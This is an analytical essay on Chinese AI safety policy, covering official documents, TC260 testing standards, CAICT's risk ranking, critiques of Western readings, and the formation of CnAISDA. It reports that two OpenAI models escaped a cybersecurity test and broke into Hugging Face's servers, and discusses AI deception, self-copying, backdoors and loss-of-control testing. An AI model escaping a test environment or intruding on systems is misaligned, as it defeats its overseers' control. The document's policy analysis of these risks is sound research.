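Sheehan looked at the text around the clause to work out what kind of safety the leaders meant. The clause is in the decision's national security section, in a subsection on "public security governance" that covers emergencies and disaster relief. Food and drug safety come earlier in the subsection, as do monitoring and early warning for biological risks. A call to strengthen cybersecurity comes just before the AI clause.

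Sheehan concluded from this that the leaders were thinking of large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics. He also ruled out "with confidence" that AI safety here meant controlling what chatbots may say. The Party deals with content from generative AI in a separate section.

This is the most careful reasoning in the article, but it rules out censorship more convincingly than it shows that the clause is about loss of control. The same subsection would also cover a faulty AI system in a power station or a terrorist getting help from a chatbot. The nearest clause is about cybersecurity, which might even suggest that hacking was the main worry. Still, Sheehan told Colville that no previous Chinese policy document at this level had directly mentioned AI safety as a matter of public safety.

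The official commentaries that followed did not settle the matter. An explainer published with the decision listed risks to employment, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but did not explicitly mention frontier AI risk. Employment is a serious concern in its own right. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* describes fears of AI unemployment that rose sharply over two years and, as best as outsiders can tell, reached senior officials.

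An opinion article in the People's Daily, the newspaper of the Party's Central Committee, came much closer to Western usage. Its writer called for research into "frontier safety technology" and for ways to keep general-purpose large models safe and controllable. Sheehan called the overall picture mixed and said the government's later actions would have to clarify it. He proposed watching whether Beijing created or strengthened institutions for frontier AI safety.

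He thought China's leaders worried at least as much about falling further behind the United States as about safety, and quoted a saying common among their advisers: "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security." He considered binding agreements on frontier AI unlikely but thought narrow technical exchanges were more feasible. He compared them to the Cold War, when the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union to prevent accidental nuclear detonations. No comparable technology existed for AI, and any exchange would first require both countries to recognise a common threat. That seemed closer in August 2024 than a year earlier.

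Citing Sheehan's 2024 article as proof that Beijing is ready for a deal overstates what he claimed. He gave more practical advice on talks in 2026.

### Control when confident, growth when behind

Eleven months later, Sheehan and his Carnegie colleague Scott Singer offered a different account of what drives Chinese AI policy. They argued that leaders loosen the rules to help companies grow when they think China is technologically weak, and reassert control when they think it is strong. Economic conditions had usually reinforced this pattern, since a government can more easily punish its companies when the economy is strong. Singer and Sheehan divided the years since 2017 into four periods.

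| Period | How leaders saw China's technology | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 to early 2020 | Catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| 2020 to late 2022 | Largely caught up | Rebound to 8.4% growth in 2021 | Crackdown on technology companies, rules on content |
| Late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | 3.1% growth in 2022, high youth unemployment | Softer rules for generative AI |
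| From early 2025 | Confident again, after DeepSeek's R1 model | Weak | Unsettled, with some signs of tighter control |

The pattern fits some large swings in policy. In the second period, regulators halted Ant Group's stock-market listing at the last minute and fined Alibaba $2.8 billion. In the third, the economic planning agency was the second of seven bodies to sign the softened rules for generative AI, after the Cyberspace Administration. The order of signatures is one measure of influence in the Chinese bureaucracy.

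On this account, how strictly Beijing regulates AI depends more on how much regulation it can sustain than on how dangerous the technology is. "Control" also meant mainly control over information and companies. During the crackdown period, regulators worried about what algorithms showed citizens, and hardly at all about operators losing control of a system.

The cycle explains only part of Sheehan's earlier evidence. Yao's most urgent warnings, Xi's initiative, the Bletchley signature and the plenum clause all date from 2023 and 2024, when leaders felt China was behind and, according to the cycle, should have been loosening controls. Something else must have put frontier safety on the agenda, and the obvious candidates are scientists and foreign summits, both of which Singer and Sheehan mention.

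The cycle does explain why so little followed. They describe progress on safety in those years as slow and "largely limited to its scientific expert community", a less positive judgement than Sheehan's in 2024. After the plenum, they add, months passed without clear signs of a safety institution connected to the government. A country trying to catch up can easily talk about safety, but binding rules might slow its companies.

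From 2025 the two explanations are harder to tell apart. DeepSeek's success restored the leaders' confidence, which would lead to tighter rules under the cycle, but so would growing fear of AI. Some measures clearly had more to do with control than with safety. Provincial officials reportedly screened DeepSeek's investors, and some of its employees reportedly surrendered their passports.

The theory has also become less useful for forecasting. It rests on only three turning points, and Singer and Sheehan acknowledged that confidence in technology and economic growth had begun to move in opposite directions for the first time since 2017. If they are right about the general pattern, American chip controls that make Chinese leaders feel further behind may also make them less willing to accept burdensome safety rules.

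### The Politburo session of April 2025

The April 2025 Politburo session that Tse cites was the first on AI since Gao's in 2018. Concordia AI noted that the Chinese government had never used the phrase "unprecedented risks and challenges" about AI before.

The call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response is more informative because it supports Sheehan's reading of the plenum. In 2024 the Party asked for monitoring and early warning of biological risks, a few lines before the clause on AI. Nine months later its leaders called for similar systems for AI. They seem to have started treating AI as a possible source of public emergencies, as Sheehan had inferred from the position of the AI clause.

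Other details suggest that frontier AI was not the focus. The official summary did not specifically mention generative AI or general intelligence. Xi spent much of the speech on data, tax incentives, training talent, and self-reliance in chips and software. The guest lecturer was Zheng Nanning, a computer vision expert who had rarely discussed large models in public.

The choice of Zheng counts against the idea that Yao's and Gao's warnings were reaching top leaders through their personal standing. Leaders who mainly wanted a briefing on loss of control would probably have invited one of them. The leaders may have heard from both in private, but there is no public record.

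### Qiushi on human survival

The later change in official language is easiest to follow in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal. In April 2025, it published the essay on national security that called for "safe/secure, reliable, and controllable" technologies, under the name of Chen Yixin, the minister of state security. Chen wrote that AI could reshape civilisation and the global balance of power, but Concordia AI found no hint of loss of control in the essay apart from the slogan about controllable technologies.

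Commentary on the journal's website was much plainer by July 2026. Zhong Yan (钟言, 2026), in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who Takes the Blame for AI That May Get Out of Control?"), discussed OpenAI's recent disclosure that two of its models had escaped from a cybersecurity test, gained access to the internet and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in search of material about the test. Zhong cited Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI escapes control completely, and the doubts of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist. Zhong concluded that more and more people regarded loss of control as a real risk.

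Zhong called for faster governance and firmly rejected any refusal to develop AI. Zhong also presented the incident as proof that the United States pays too little attention to safety. The commentary cited only foreign AI experts and did not mention Yao or Gao. Chinese scientists may therefore be only one source of official concern. Accidents at American companies may be another, and they are also politically easier to discuss in a Party outlet.

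*Qiushi* went further on 16 November 2026, when it published Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"). Qing wrote that frontier models already showed signs of breaking free of human constraints. During an intelligence explosion, Qing added, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations, which might even threaten human survival.

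According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in so authoritative an outlet. The post also gives reasons for caution. Some people may read the essay as the journal's own view and not as a change of policy. Some Chinese readers also take the term for intelligence explosion, *zhineng baofa*, to mean something looser, like an "intelligence burst". This looser reading does not weaken the passage much, since the same sentence also mentions AI's conflicting goals and the threat to survival.

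Whose view it is matters more. On 27 November the journal's website reissued the first part of the essay as *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026) ("What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?"), with the sentence about human survival intact. The editors evidently did not regard the sentence as a mistake, though that does not make it a decision by the leadership.

Sheehan's method of reading a clause in context also helps here. The warning comes near the end of a paragraph on dangers that cross borders, after deepfakes, AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and Qing introduces it as more alarming than any of these. Most of the essay covers other topics, including poor countries' lack of computing power, the slow pace of international standard-setting, and the export controls of "individual countries". Qing wants firm red lines and AI that always stays under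 human control, but also wants industry to have room to experiment.

Qing believes that AI may threaten human survival, but recommends that cooperation start with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health monitoring and disaster relief. Qing names joint risk assessment among the areas where distrust between major powers has made progress difficult. The advice may disappoint people who hope for talks about loss of control.

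The essay does not call for a slowdown. Two months earlier, in the state-run Global Times article *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, Qi (2026) had quoted Chinese experts who thought that both sides of the American debate wanted to contain China. Opinion outside government was less hostile. Three days after the *Qiushi* essay, Sheehan and Sophie Zhuang reported in *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (2026) that people in Chinese technology and policy circles were sceptical of a slowdown but did not reject it outright, much like their counterparts in the United States.

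## What Chinese standards say about extreme AI risk

Technical standards come closer to requiring companies to test their models than an essay in *Qiushi* does, and they show in more detail than a speech what Chinese regulators expect of a safe model. Many of them come from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which works under the Cyberspace Administration. Its drafting groups include state institutes, universities and the companies that will have to meet the standards.

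### How a rule reaches a company

The standards trace back to the interim rules for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration issued in July 2023. Article 17 requires providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people to register their models and pass a security assessment before release, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) explain in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Providers must show, among other things, that their models uphold "core socialist values", avoid discrimination and respect people's rights, but the rules include no way to measure any of this.

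TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), usually called TC260-003, filled that gap. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's New National Standard* distinguishes mandatory national standards, recommended national standards and TC260's technical documents, which often serve as "quasi-standards" until a national standard exists. TC260-003 was a technical document, so it ranked low formally, but companies had to follow it in the assessment report they submitted for registration.

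A start-up that wants to offer a chatbot to the Chinese public may build on another company's model only if that model is already on the register. Before collecting text from a website, its staff must check a sample, and they may not use the site if more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information. They must check again after collecting the text. They must then read at least 4,000 random items from the whole training set, of which at least 96% must be clean, and use software to check at least a tenth of the set, of which at least 98% must be clean.

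Next, the start-up writes at least 2,000 test questions and updates them every month. People review the model's answers to 1,000 of them, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the listed risks. The start-up repeats the test with a keyword filter and again with a classifier, a program trained to recognise bad answers. In a separate test, the model must refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions that it should refuse. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second sample on subjects such as China's political system, history and national heroes, so a company can't pass by making its chatbot silent about politics.

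The start-up may do all this itself or pay someone else. China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification* (2026) gives reported prices of about $2,000 to $11,000 for outside help with one filing. If the company does its own testing, its legal representative, the head of the safety assessment and the head of the legal review sign the report, which goes to the regulator. More than 700 generative models were on the register by the end of 2025. After launch, the company has to monitor the service, suspend users who repeatedly enter prohibited material, and reassess the model after important updates.

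### What has a pass mark

TC260-003 lists 31 risks. Eight are classed as violations of core socialist values, including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial offences such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers in sensitive services such as medicine. The question bank must have at least 50 questions for each risk in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others.

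One sentence of the general provisions covers extreme risks. It requires companies to pay close attention to long-term risks and to be cautious about AI that may be able to deceive humans, copy itself or modify itself. Companies must also watch for the use of generative AI to write malware or create biological or chemical weapons.

| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
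| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | 96% clean |
| Training data, by software | 10% of the total | 98% clean |
| Answers to test questions | 1,000 questions for each of three methods | 90% clean |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 | At most 5% refused |
| Deception, self-copying, self-modification | None | None |
| Malware, biological and chemical weapons | None | None |

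The sentence is also weakened by its position in chapter 4, because the assessment report only has to cover chapters 5 to 8. A company could report that it fully met the requirements without testing whether its model deceives people. The question bank might still include questions about weapons under terrorism or "other content prohibited by laws", so the tests may catch some misuse, but none of the 31 risks resembles a model that escapes its operators.

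In April 2025 the government turned TC260-003 into a recommended national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China, 2025), which took effect that November. The new standard kept the 31 risks and the main pass marks but dropped the sentence about deception, self-copying and weapons. It also moved much of the testing method into an appendix "for reference" and added regular checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that change how a model behaves.

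The drafters removed the vague instruction instead of turning it into a test, and the standard gives no reason. They may have thought that a national standard should contain only requirements that someone can check, or they may have preferred to deal with extreme risks elsewhere.

### The 2025 roadmap

TC260 does address extreme risks in its AI Safety Governance Framework, first published in September 2024 and updated each September since. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) treats version 2.0 as a roadmap for future standards. That version covers nearly thirty risks and pairs them with technical countermeasures.

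Sheehan and Singer considered the framework the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks from open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Defects in such a model can spread to every product built on it, and criminals can retrain it for their own purposes. The framework proposes little more than stronger assessment of how defects spread, a response Sheehan and Singer found "unsatisfying".

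The framework acknowledges that extremists could use AI to obtain knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles, and tells developers to keep sensitive data on these subjects out of training. To address loss of control, it calls for humans to make the final decision at critical stages, and for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations.

The last two ideas work best for a model that runs on its developer's servers. Many of China's leading models are open, and a developer cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. The framework mentions both dangers but offers no good way to address them together.

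Chinese documents use "loss of control" to describe several different concerns. The framework's English text describes the spread of weapons knowledge as "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities", which is a form of misuse and does not involve a model escaping its operators. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from CISS, a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI.

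The Cyberspace Administration guided the drafting of the framework, and TC260 published it with the national computer emergency response centre. The acknowledgements list government-linked technical bodies, research labs, universities, and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei. Because its contributors were so varied, the framework is better evidence of expert opinion than a paper by one scientist, but it does not show how strongly each contributor cared about each risk.

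Two Chinese experts emphasized version 2.0's coverage of extreme risks. Hong Yanqing of the Beijing Institute of Technology wrote that it had brought existential risks "into policy considerations". Wang Yingchun of Shanghai AI Lab, in a commentary for the regulator's website that China Daily reported, described a "major leap" from simply preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control. Hong is also listed as a drafter of TC260-003, and Wang as a drafter of the 2025 national standard. They probably know the committee's thinking well but are not independent judges of its work.

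The framework is not binding. Sheehan and Singer compared it to the voluntary guidance on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but expected China to turn its version into binding standards and regulatory tools much faster. They thought it was meant mainly for Chinese officials and developers, partly because TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the UN General Assembly the following week. If so, it is less likely to have been written to impress foreigners.

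Sheehan and Singer made few recommendations of their own. They highlighted the framework's call for a national AI safety assessment system and argued that China would need very good testing to make advanced AI safer without heavy regulation. They cautioned that controlling political content had been the main purpose of China's binding AI rules and would probably remain so, and that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk "in both rhetoric and practice". They also did not think the framework laid the groundwork for any particular international agreement.

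### Which standards had appeared by late 2026

Version 2.0 was partly a promise of future standards. TC260 had already published a draft list of 24 current and future standards in January 2025. According to Concordia AI, the list included planned standards on loss of control, alignment and the safety of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. The list also included a proposed guide to building guardrails against loss of control, but it was unclear whether anyone had started writing it.

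TC260's standards for labelling AI-generated content came first. Sheehan and Singer reported in October 2025 that they were already in force. In September 2025 the committee also issued a guide to emergencies involving generative AI services. According to Zhang and colleagues, the guide sets out ten categories of incident and four levels of severity, with steps for preparation, monitoring, response and recovery. It covers AI-generated cyberattacks and tampering with models, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

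Grading AI by risk has taken longer. Version 2.0 proposed grading AI systems by how intelligent they are, what they are for and how widely people use them. Ten days later TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard. A draft appeared on 15 July 2026, with five levels from low to "extraordinarily major". China Briefing and Digital Policy Alert's *National Standard on Security Classification and Grading Method for Cybersecurity Technology* (2026) both give the deadline for comments as 13 September 2027. The year could be a mistake, since 13 September 2026 would be exactly 60 days after publication. Neither source records a final version. The draft grades applications, so a powerful model that a company has not yet put to use might have no grade.

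TC260 also published a guide to general principles for the security of AI applications in January 2026 and a guide on ethics in May. The draft of the ethics guide listed the weakening of human control as one of five main risks, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee closes consultation on Ethical Security Guidelines* (2026). In July the committee began looking for people to write documents for finance, healthcare and broadcasting. China Briefing's account of this work mentions neither a standard on loss of control nor a guardrails guide.

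The framework itself, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (September 2026), went further. It describes AI as already showing signs of recursive self-improvement, in which systems help improve themselves. Its preface calls for vigilance over whether the technology's speed and direction will exceed what humans can foresee and control. It also has a new appendix on managing the risks of agents, but it names promoting innovation as the first priority.

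Version 3.0 is not binding either. In the state broadcaster 央视新闻's interview *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the legal scholar Wen Yuheng called it a "yardstick" that regulators can use when they judge a company. That gives companies a reason to read it, but it is hard to enforce without specific criteria. Since the January 2025 plan, TC260 had written two frameworks that treated loss of control as increasingly serious, but had published no known test for it.

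### A think tank's ranking

The slow progress makes sense if the people who write and run the tests consider other risks more urgent. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, gave loss of control medium-to-low priority in its November 2025 report, which suggests that some of them do. CAICT has a central role in AI standards and testing, so its priorities affect what companies check.

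CAICT proposed ranking risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology. According to *AI Safety in China #24*, severe and likely harms that current systems already cause ranked highest. Data leaks from chatbots in certain industries had medium priority because they do limited damage but happen often. Loss of control ranked below these leaks because its low likelihood and immature technology outweighed its very high severity. CAICT still advised long-term monitoring and technical preparation for it.

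Weighting harms by their probability is a reasonable way to divide a testing budget, but it can leave a country unprepared for a disaster that arrives early, because unlikely risks get low priority even when the harm would be extreme. The report also did not cover AI's role in biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, although CAICT's president had publicly stressed the importance of these risks.

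The ranking is also dated, because two of its three factors, likelihood and technical maturity, change as AI improves. Less than a year later, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test, and TC260 described self-improvement as a trend already under way. CAICT's method might now rank loss of control higher. Still, an official can sincerely believe that loss of control would be terrible and spend this year's budget on data leaks, so the ranking is a useful corrective to TC260's framework, which lists many risks without ordering them.

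### The China Media Project's objection

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, argued that Western researchers were imagining a convergence between Chinese and Western views because both sides used the words "AI safety". Colville criticized Sheehan, Singer and Jack Clark, among others. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had written that "China cares about the same safety risks as us".

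In December 2024, 17 Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, pledged to test their models for safety. Singer had cited the pledge as evidence of a "surprising consensus" with foreign developers. Colville answered that the companies already knew what the state meant by a safety test, because TC260-003 had been public since February. Ten of the 17 had contributed to the national standard that followed it, as had two scientists who had written a paper on international AI safety with Singer and Sheehan. Colville concluded that the pledge probably reflected the same idea of safety as the standard, in which the Party leads and its political security comes first.

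Colville illustrated what this meant in practice with sample test questions marketed as a supplement to the standard. An important body in the drafting process had helped write them. The questions treated advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and Taiwan's democratisation as "undermining national unity". Academic research or public art could count as terrorism or extremism, and bad publicity abroad as a danger to national security.

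Colville then asked three Chinese models, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The Zhipu and DeepSeek models recommended none and praised the government's work for ethnic groups. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some programmes but added government-sponsored ones and a reminder about national unity. Zhipu's model also denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process", although the company regularly sends people to international AI safety meetings.

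Colville objected to more than censorship, tracing the constraints on companies and scientists to the Party's wish to use AI as a source of national strength. Companies can't legally launch a model that fails the regulator's tests, so a company's signature on a pledge is weak evidence of what its staff would choose. Colville also noted that some Western lists of catastrophic AI risks include AI that helps authoritarian governments control information. By that definition, complying with the Chinese standard contributes to one of the disasters that AI safety work is supposed to prevent. Colville still thought scientists and policymakers were right to seek dialogue on catastrophic risks, provided they didn't mistake it for agreement on values.

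Much of this is persuasive. The standard does list political content first and give it more test questions than most other risks, and CAICT reported that Chinese safety tests focus more on domestic law and values, while foreign ones focus more on frontier risks. The trial of three chatbots is small, but its result is what one would expect from the standard.

The argument that shared words hide different meanings is weaker for "loss of control". China Media Project's *Responding to AI Risks* (2024) noted that the first version of TC260's framework covered AI that becomes autonomous and tries to seize control from humans, which is very close to what a Western researcher would mean by the term. Chinese regulators can both want to censor chatbots and fear that AI will escape control, though the documents suggest that censorship is the more urgent concern for them.

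Companies can still do safety work voluntarily under political control. According to Zhang and colleagues, DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyber offence, although no known rule required it to. It did not publish the results. Because the Party has a hold over companies, their safety work could end quickly if officials came to see it as a hindrance, but they would also have little choice about doing it if Beijing required it.

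### Could the same tests serve other purposes?

Zhang and colleagues give the best reply to Colville's article, although they don't address it directly. They concede that current Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and security problems. But those rules have already introduced pre-release assessments, continuous monitoring and numerical pass marks, which regulators could extend to catastrophic risks. Zhang and colleagues recommend that regulators require tests for dangerous abilities, and that developers commit in advance to specific precautions if a model crosses a threshold, as several Western companies do.

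Geng Hong of Fudan University, a co-author of the paper, seems to have helped draft the 2025 national standard, since the list of drafters includes a Hong Geng and Fudan was one of the drafting organisations. If so, the reply draws on some inside knowledge, but Geng also has an interest in showing that the standard is useful.

The evidence supports them on misuse. A refusal test works much the same way whether the forbidden question is about Taiwan or nerve gas, and companies already have the staff, the question banks and the duty to report. CAICT has shown that a Chinese state body can test for misuse and publish embarrassing results. It examined 15 open coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu and rated nine medium risk and two high risk. People without expertise got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. When testers used more advanced tricks, the models refused less than 40%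 of the time.

Those results also suggest that content tests don't make models safer in general. All three companies had chatbots approved for use in China, yet their coding models would often help an attacker. Regulators would have to add tests specifically for misuse.

Loss of control is a harder case. A test with a 90% pass mark tolerates one bad answer in ten, which may be acceptable for rude or inaccurate text but makes little sense for a model that copies itself to another server. Testers would also need to watch a model act over many steps, perhaps in a setting that appears unmonitored, which a bank of questions doesn't allow. Registration applies only to services offered to the public, so a company could use a very capable model for its own research for months before it had to show the regulator anything. Losing control of the model may matter most during that period.

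Regulators' record since 2024 does not suggest they are close to making the change. They finished the labelling standards quickly and turned TC260-003 into a national standard in 14 months, but the national standard omits the sentence on deception and self-copying. More ordinary tests were missing too. In 央视新闻's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei, an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology centre, said that China still lacked regular professional testing for poisoned training data and backdoors in open-source components, and of the strength of guardrails. Wang's centre helped write version 3.0, according to 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), the state news agency's report of its release.

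The reply shows that China could fairly easily add tests for misuse to its registration system if its leaders chose to. To test for loss of control, regulators would need new kinds of tests and the power to require them before a model reaches the public.

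## The search for a Chinese AI safety institute to talk to

Foreign officials who wanted to compare safety tests with China first had to find a Chinese organisation to do it with. Britain and the United States had announced AI safety institutes at the Bletchley summit in November 2023, but China had no equivalent. These institutes are government bodies whose technical staff test advanced models for dangerous abilities, do research, contribute to standards and work with similar bodies abroad.

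A year later, the US Commerce Department hosted the first meeting of an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. The network's members were nine countries and the European Union. Some Chinese experts joined parts of the meeting, but China was not a member. *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025), from DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, lists the explanations that observers privately offered for its absence from the network. Chinese ministries may have been slow to agree on an unfamiliar kind of institution, or the organisers may have preferred like-minded partners. Officials in Beijing may also have feared the embarrassment of founding an institute and not being invited.

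### The candidates in October 2024

Shortly before that meeting, Elmgren and Guest (2024), in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, looked for existing Chinese bodies that could fill the role of an AI safety institute (AISI). They read English-language work on Chinese AI governance, including Concordia AI's reports and Sheehan's articles, then searched in Mandarin on Google, the Chinese search engine Sogou and Chinese government websites.

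Elmgren and Guest required a body to do at least one of the main jobs of the American and British institutes, which they defined as technical research (including safety tests), standards and cooperation. If that job was only a sideline, they looked for more than one sign of it, such as several publications. The body also had to be part of the government or closely linked to it, because they thought such bodies would have more influence on policy and be more natural partners for a foreign government institute. This condition excluded most university and company research groups. Elmgren and Guest considered five bodies the most promising.

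| Institution | What it is | Suggested topics | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT | Think tank under the industry ministry | Testing | Its tests also cover "public order and morality" |
| Shanghai AI Lab | State-backed research institute | Research, testing and international cooperation | Safety is not its stated focus |
| TC260 | National standards committee | Standards | Covers many technologies, so foreigners should approach the members who work on AI safety |
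| Institute for AI International Governance | Policy institute at Tsinghua University | International cooperation | Does policy research, not technical work |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | State-backed research institute | International cooperation | Its "safety" tests include slander of the Communist Party |

A body's government links often both qualified it for the list and gave reason to be wary of it. Peng Cheng Lab had done some safety research, and its director, Gao Wen, had written about catastrophe as early as 2021, but Elmgren and Guest thought the lab less suitable because of its close links to the Chinese military. They called the Cyberspace Administration an undesirable partner because of its central role in censorship, especially if an exchange might pass on technology with military uses. But they also expected that the Cyberspace Administration would probably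 make the decision if China ever blocked a model on safety grounds. A foreign institute that followed their advice would therefore be talking to people who could test a model, without reaching the agency likely to block one.

Elmgren and Guest added that a place on the list was not blanket approval, and that some kinds of engagement might do more harm than good. Their method also favoured institutions already visible to English-speaking readers, though the Mandarin searches were a partial check on this. Concordia AI, one of their main sources, had worked with CAICT to collect examples of good safety practice.

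### From rival bids to a launch in Paris

By then several groups in China already wanted to become the national AI safety institute. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs the contest from dozens of interviews and a survey of hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. The idea of a Chinese institute first drew public support in June 2024, at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, where several Chinese panellists responded enthusiastically to comments by the American AI researcher Max Tegmark. In July the Third Plenum called for an AI safety supervision system, which some took as a sign that the leadership might approve an institute.

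Over the following months, safety institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and people set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese institute. Zeng Yi announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June and later led a safety institute for the city of Beijing. In September he showed a slide at the United Nations about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly comparable to foreign safety institutes. No official announcement followed for months.

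The result was a coalition, the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Its eight members are Tsinghua University, Peking University, the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Lab, CAICT, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, and the China Center for Information Industry Development (CCID). DigiChina noticed that Zeng's city institute and a similar one in Shanghai were missing, although Zeng is a professor at the Institute of Automation.

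Singer and colleagues credit the coalition largely to people with connections both abroad and in government. They name Andrew Yao, Xue Lan, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs who now leads Tsinghua's security studies centre. Yao brought scientific prestige, and Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet. Fu is not listed on CnAISDA's website but became its main public advocate. She announced in Paris, and in an article for the South China Morning Post, that it was China's equivalent of the foreign institutes. In the article, she also defended open models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings about them. This position suited Chinese industry, which makes many of the best open models.

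The membership largely matches the 2024 shortlist. Three of the five recommended bodies are members, and a fourth belongs to Tsinghua. TC260, the committee that writes most of the test requirements, and the Cyberspace Administration, the regulator that enforces them, are not formally part of the body that talks to foreigners. CCID's membership surprised Singer and colleagues most. CCID is part of the industry ministry, helps run more than twenty industry organisations and has an arm that works with military industry, but it had little connection to AI. They guessed that it would provide administrative support or speak for economic development among members more concerned with safety.

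CnAISDA had no staff, research teams or budget of its own that Singer and colleagues could find, and its address and telephone number were Tsinghua's. The British institute started with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. CnAISDA did not test models itself, although CAICT, Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy did. Canada, France and India also built their institutes as networks of existing organisations, so this structure alone does not show a lack of seriousness. It also meant the Chinese government did not have to choose among rival organisations.

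CnAISDA's launch document was more explicit about extreme risks than its structure would suggest. It called for scientific agreement on red lines and for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. The Chinese text also names those risks but calls only for early warning, without mentioning thresholds. France and India had announced their institutes a month earlier without discussing whether advanced AI might be hard to control. The CnAISDA document clearly used "safety" in the Bletchley sense, at least for its Paris audience. CnAISDA's name also varies with the audience, with "safety" before "development" in English and after it in Chinese.

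### What Beijing wanted from it

Singer and colleagues thought CnAISDA's founders were genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government's support "likely stems primarily from aspirations for global participation". They described CnAISDA as a passport to important conversations about AI.

Their evidence for this is indirect, because no official had explained the decision. CnAISDA's functions were almost entirely international. It was launched at a foreign summit, its website was only in English, and it placed no new duties on Chinese companies. DigiChina had independently reached a similar view before the launch. The conclusion is somewhat more credible because Carnegie convenes US–China discussions itself and so had more to gain from the opposite conclusion.

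CnAISDA can be useful even if it was created for status. Before February 2025, foreign institutes had to guess which of several rival groups spoke for China, and CnAISDA gave them a single organization to contact. It also raised the standing of people who had warned about loss of control for years. If Beijing wants recognition from other institutes, those institutes may be able to ask for something in return, such as test results or a common method for measuring risk.

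A government that mainly wants to be included in the discussions has little reason to give its representatives money or powers once they are included. CnAISDA can't require a Chinese company to hand over a model or change one. A foreign tester who wants technical results may learn more by going directly to Shanghai AI Lab. Singer and colleagues could only suggest that Xi's April 2025 speech to the Politburo might be a sign of the founders' influence on the leadership.

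The American side had obstacles too. The founding director of the US institute resigned soon after Donald Trump returned to office, and in June 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March 2025 Washington also put the Beijing Academy on the Entity List, which bars American organisations from supplying it with technology. The listing does not forbid all contact, but it is hard to say when a conversation about testing methods becomes a transfer of technology, so American researchers may avoid such conversations.

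Singer and colleagues thought Britain and Singapore were more likely partners. The British institute had already approached Chinese organisations, and Singapore had worked with the Beijing Academy on red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Four months before CnAISDA was launched, Singer (2024) had urged Britain's foreign secretary in *How the UK Should Engage China at AI's Frontier* to raise AI safety in Beijing.

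### The first test, in July 2025

In their paper, Singer and colleagues proposed the July 2025 World AI Conference in Shanghai as an early test of CnAISDA's influence in China. They wanted to see how seriously top leaders discussed frontier AI safety and whether concrete commitments followed.

Premier Li Qiang opened the conference and said that humans should always control AI. Concordia AI, which held its own forum there, found his message very similar to the one he had given a year earlier. Zheng Nanning, who had lectured the Politburo on AI that April, gave a more informative speech. He warned that AI in charge of its own training could "exceed the boundaries of human forecasts and control". He had not spoken publicly on such risks before. His speech makes it more likely that the Politburo had heard about loss of control, although the official summary of the April session does not mention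 it.

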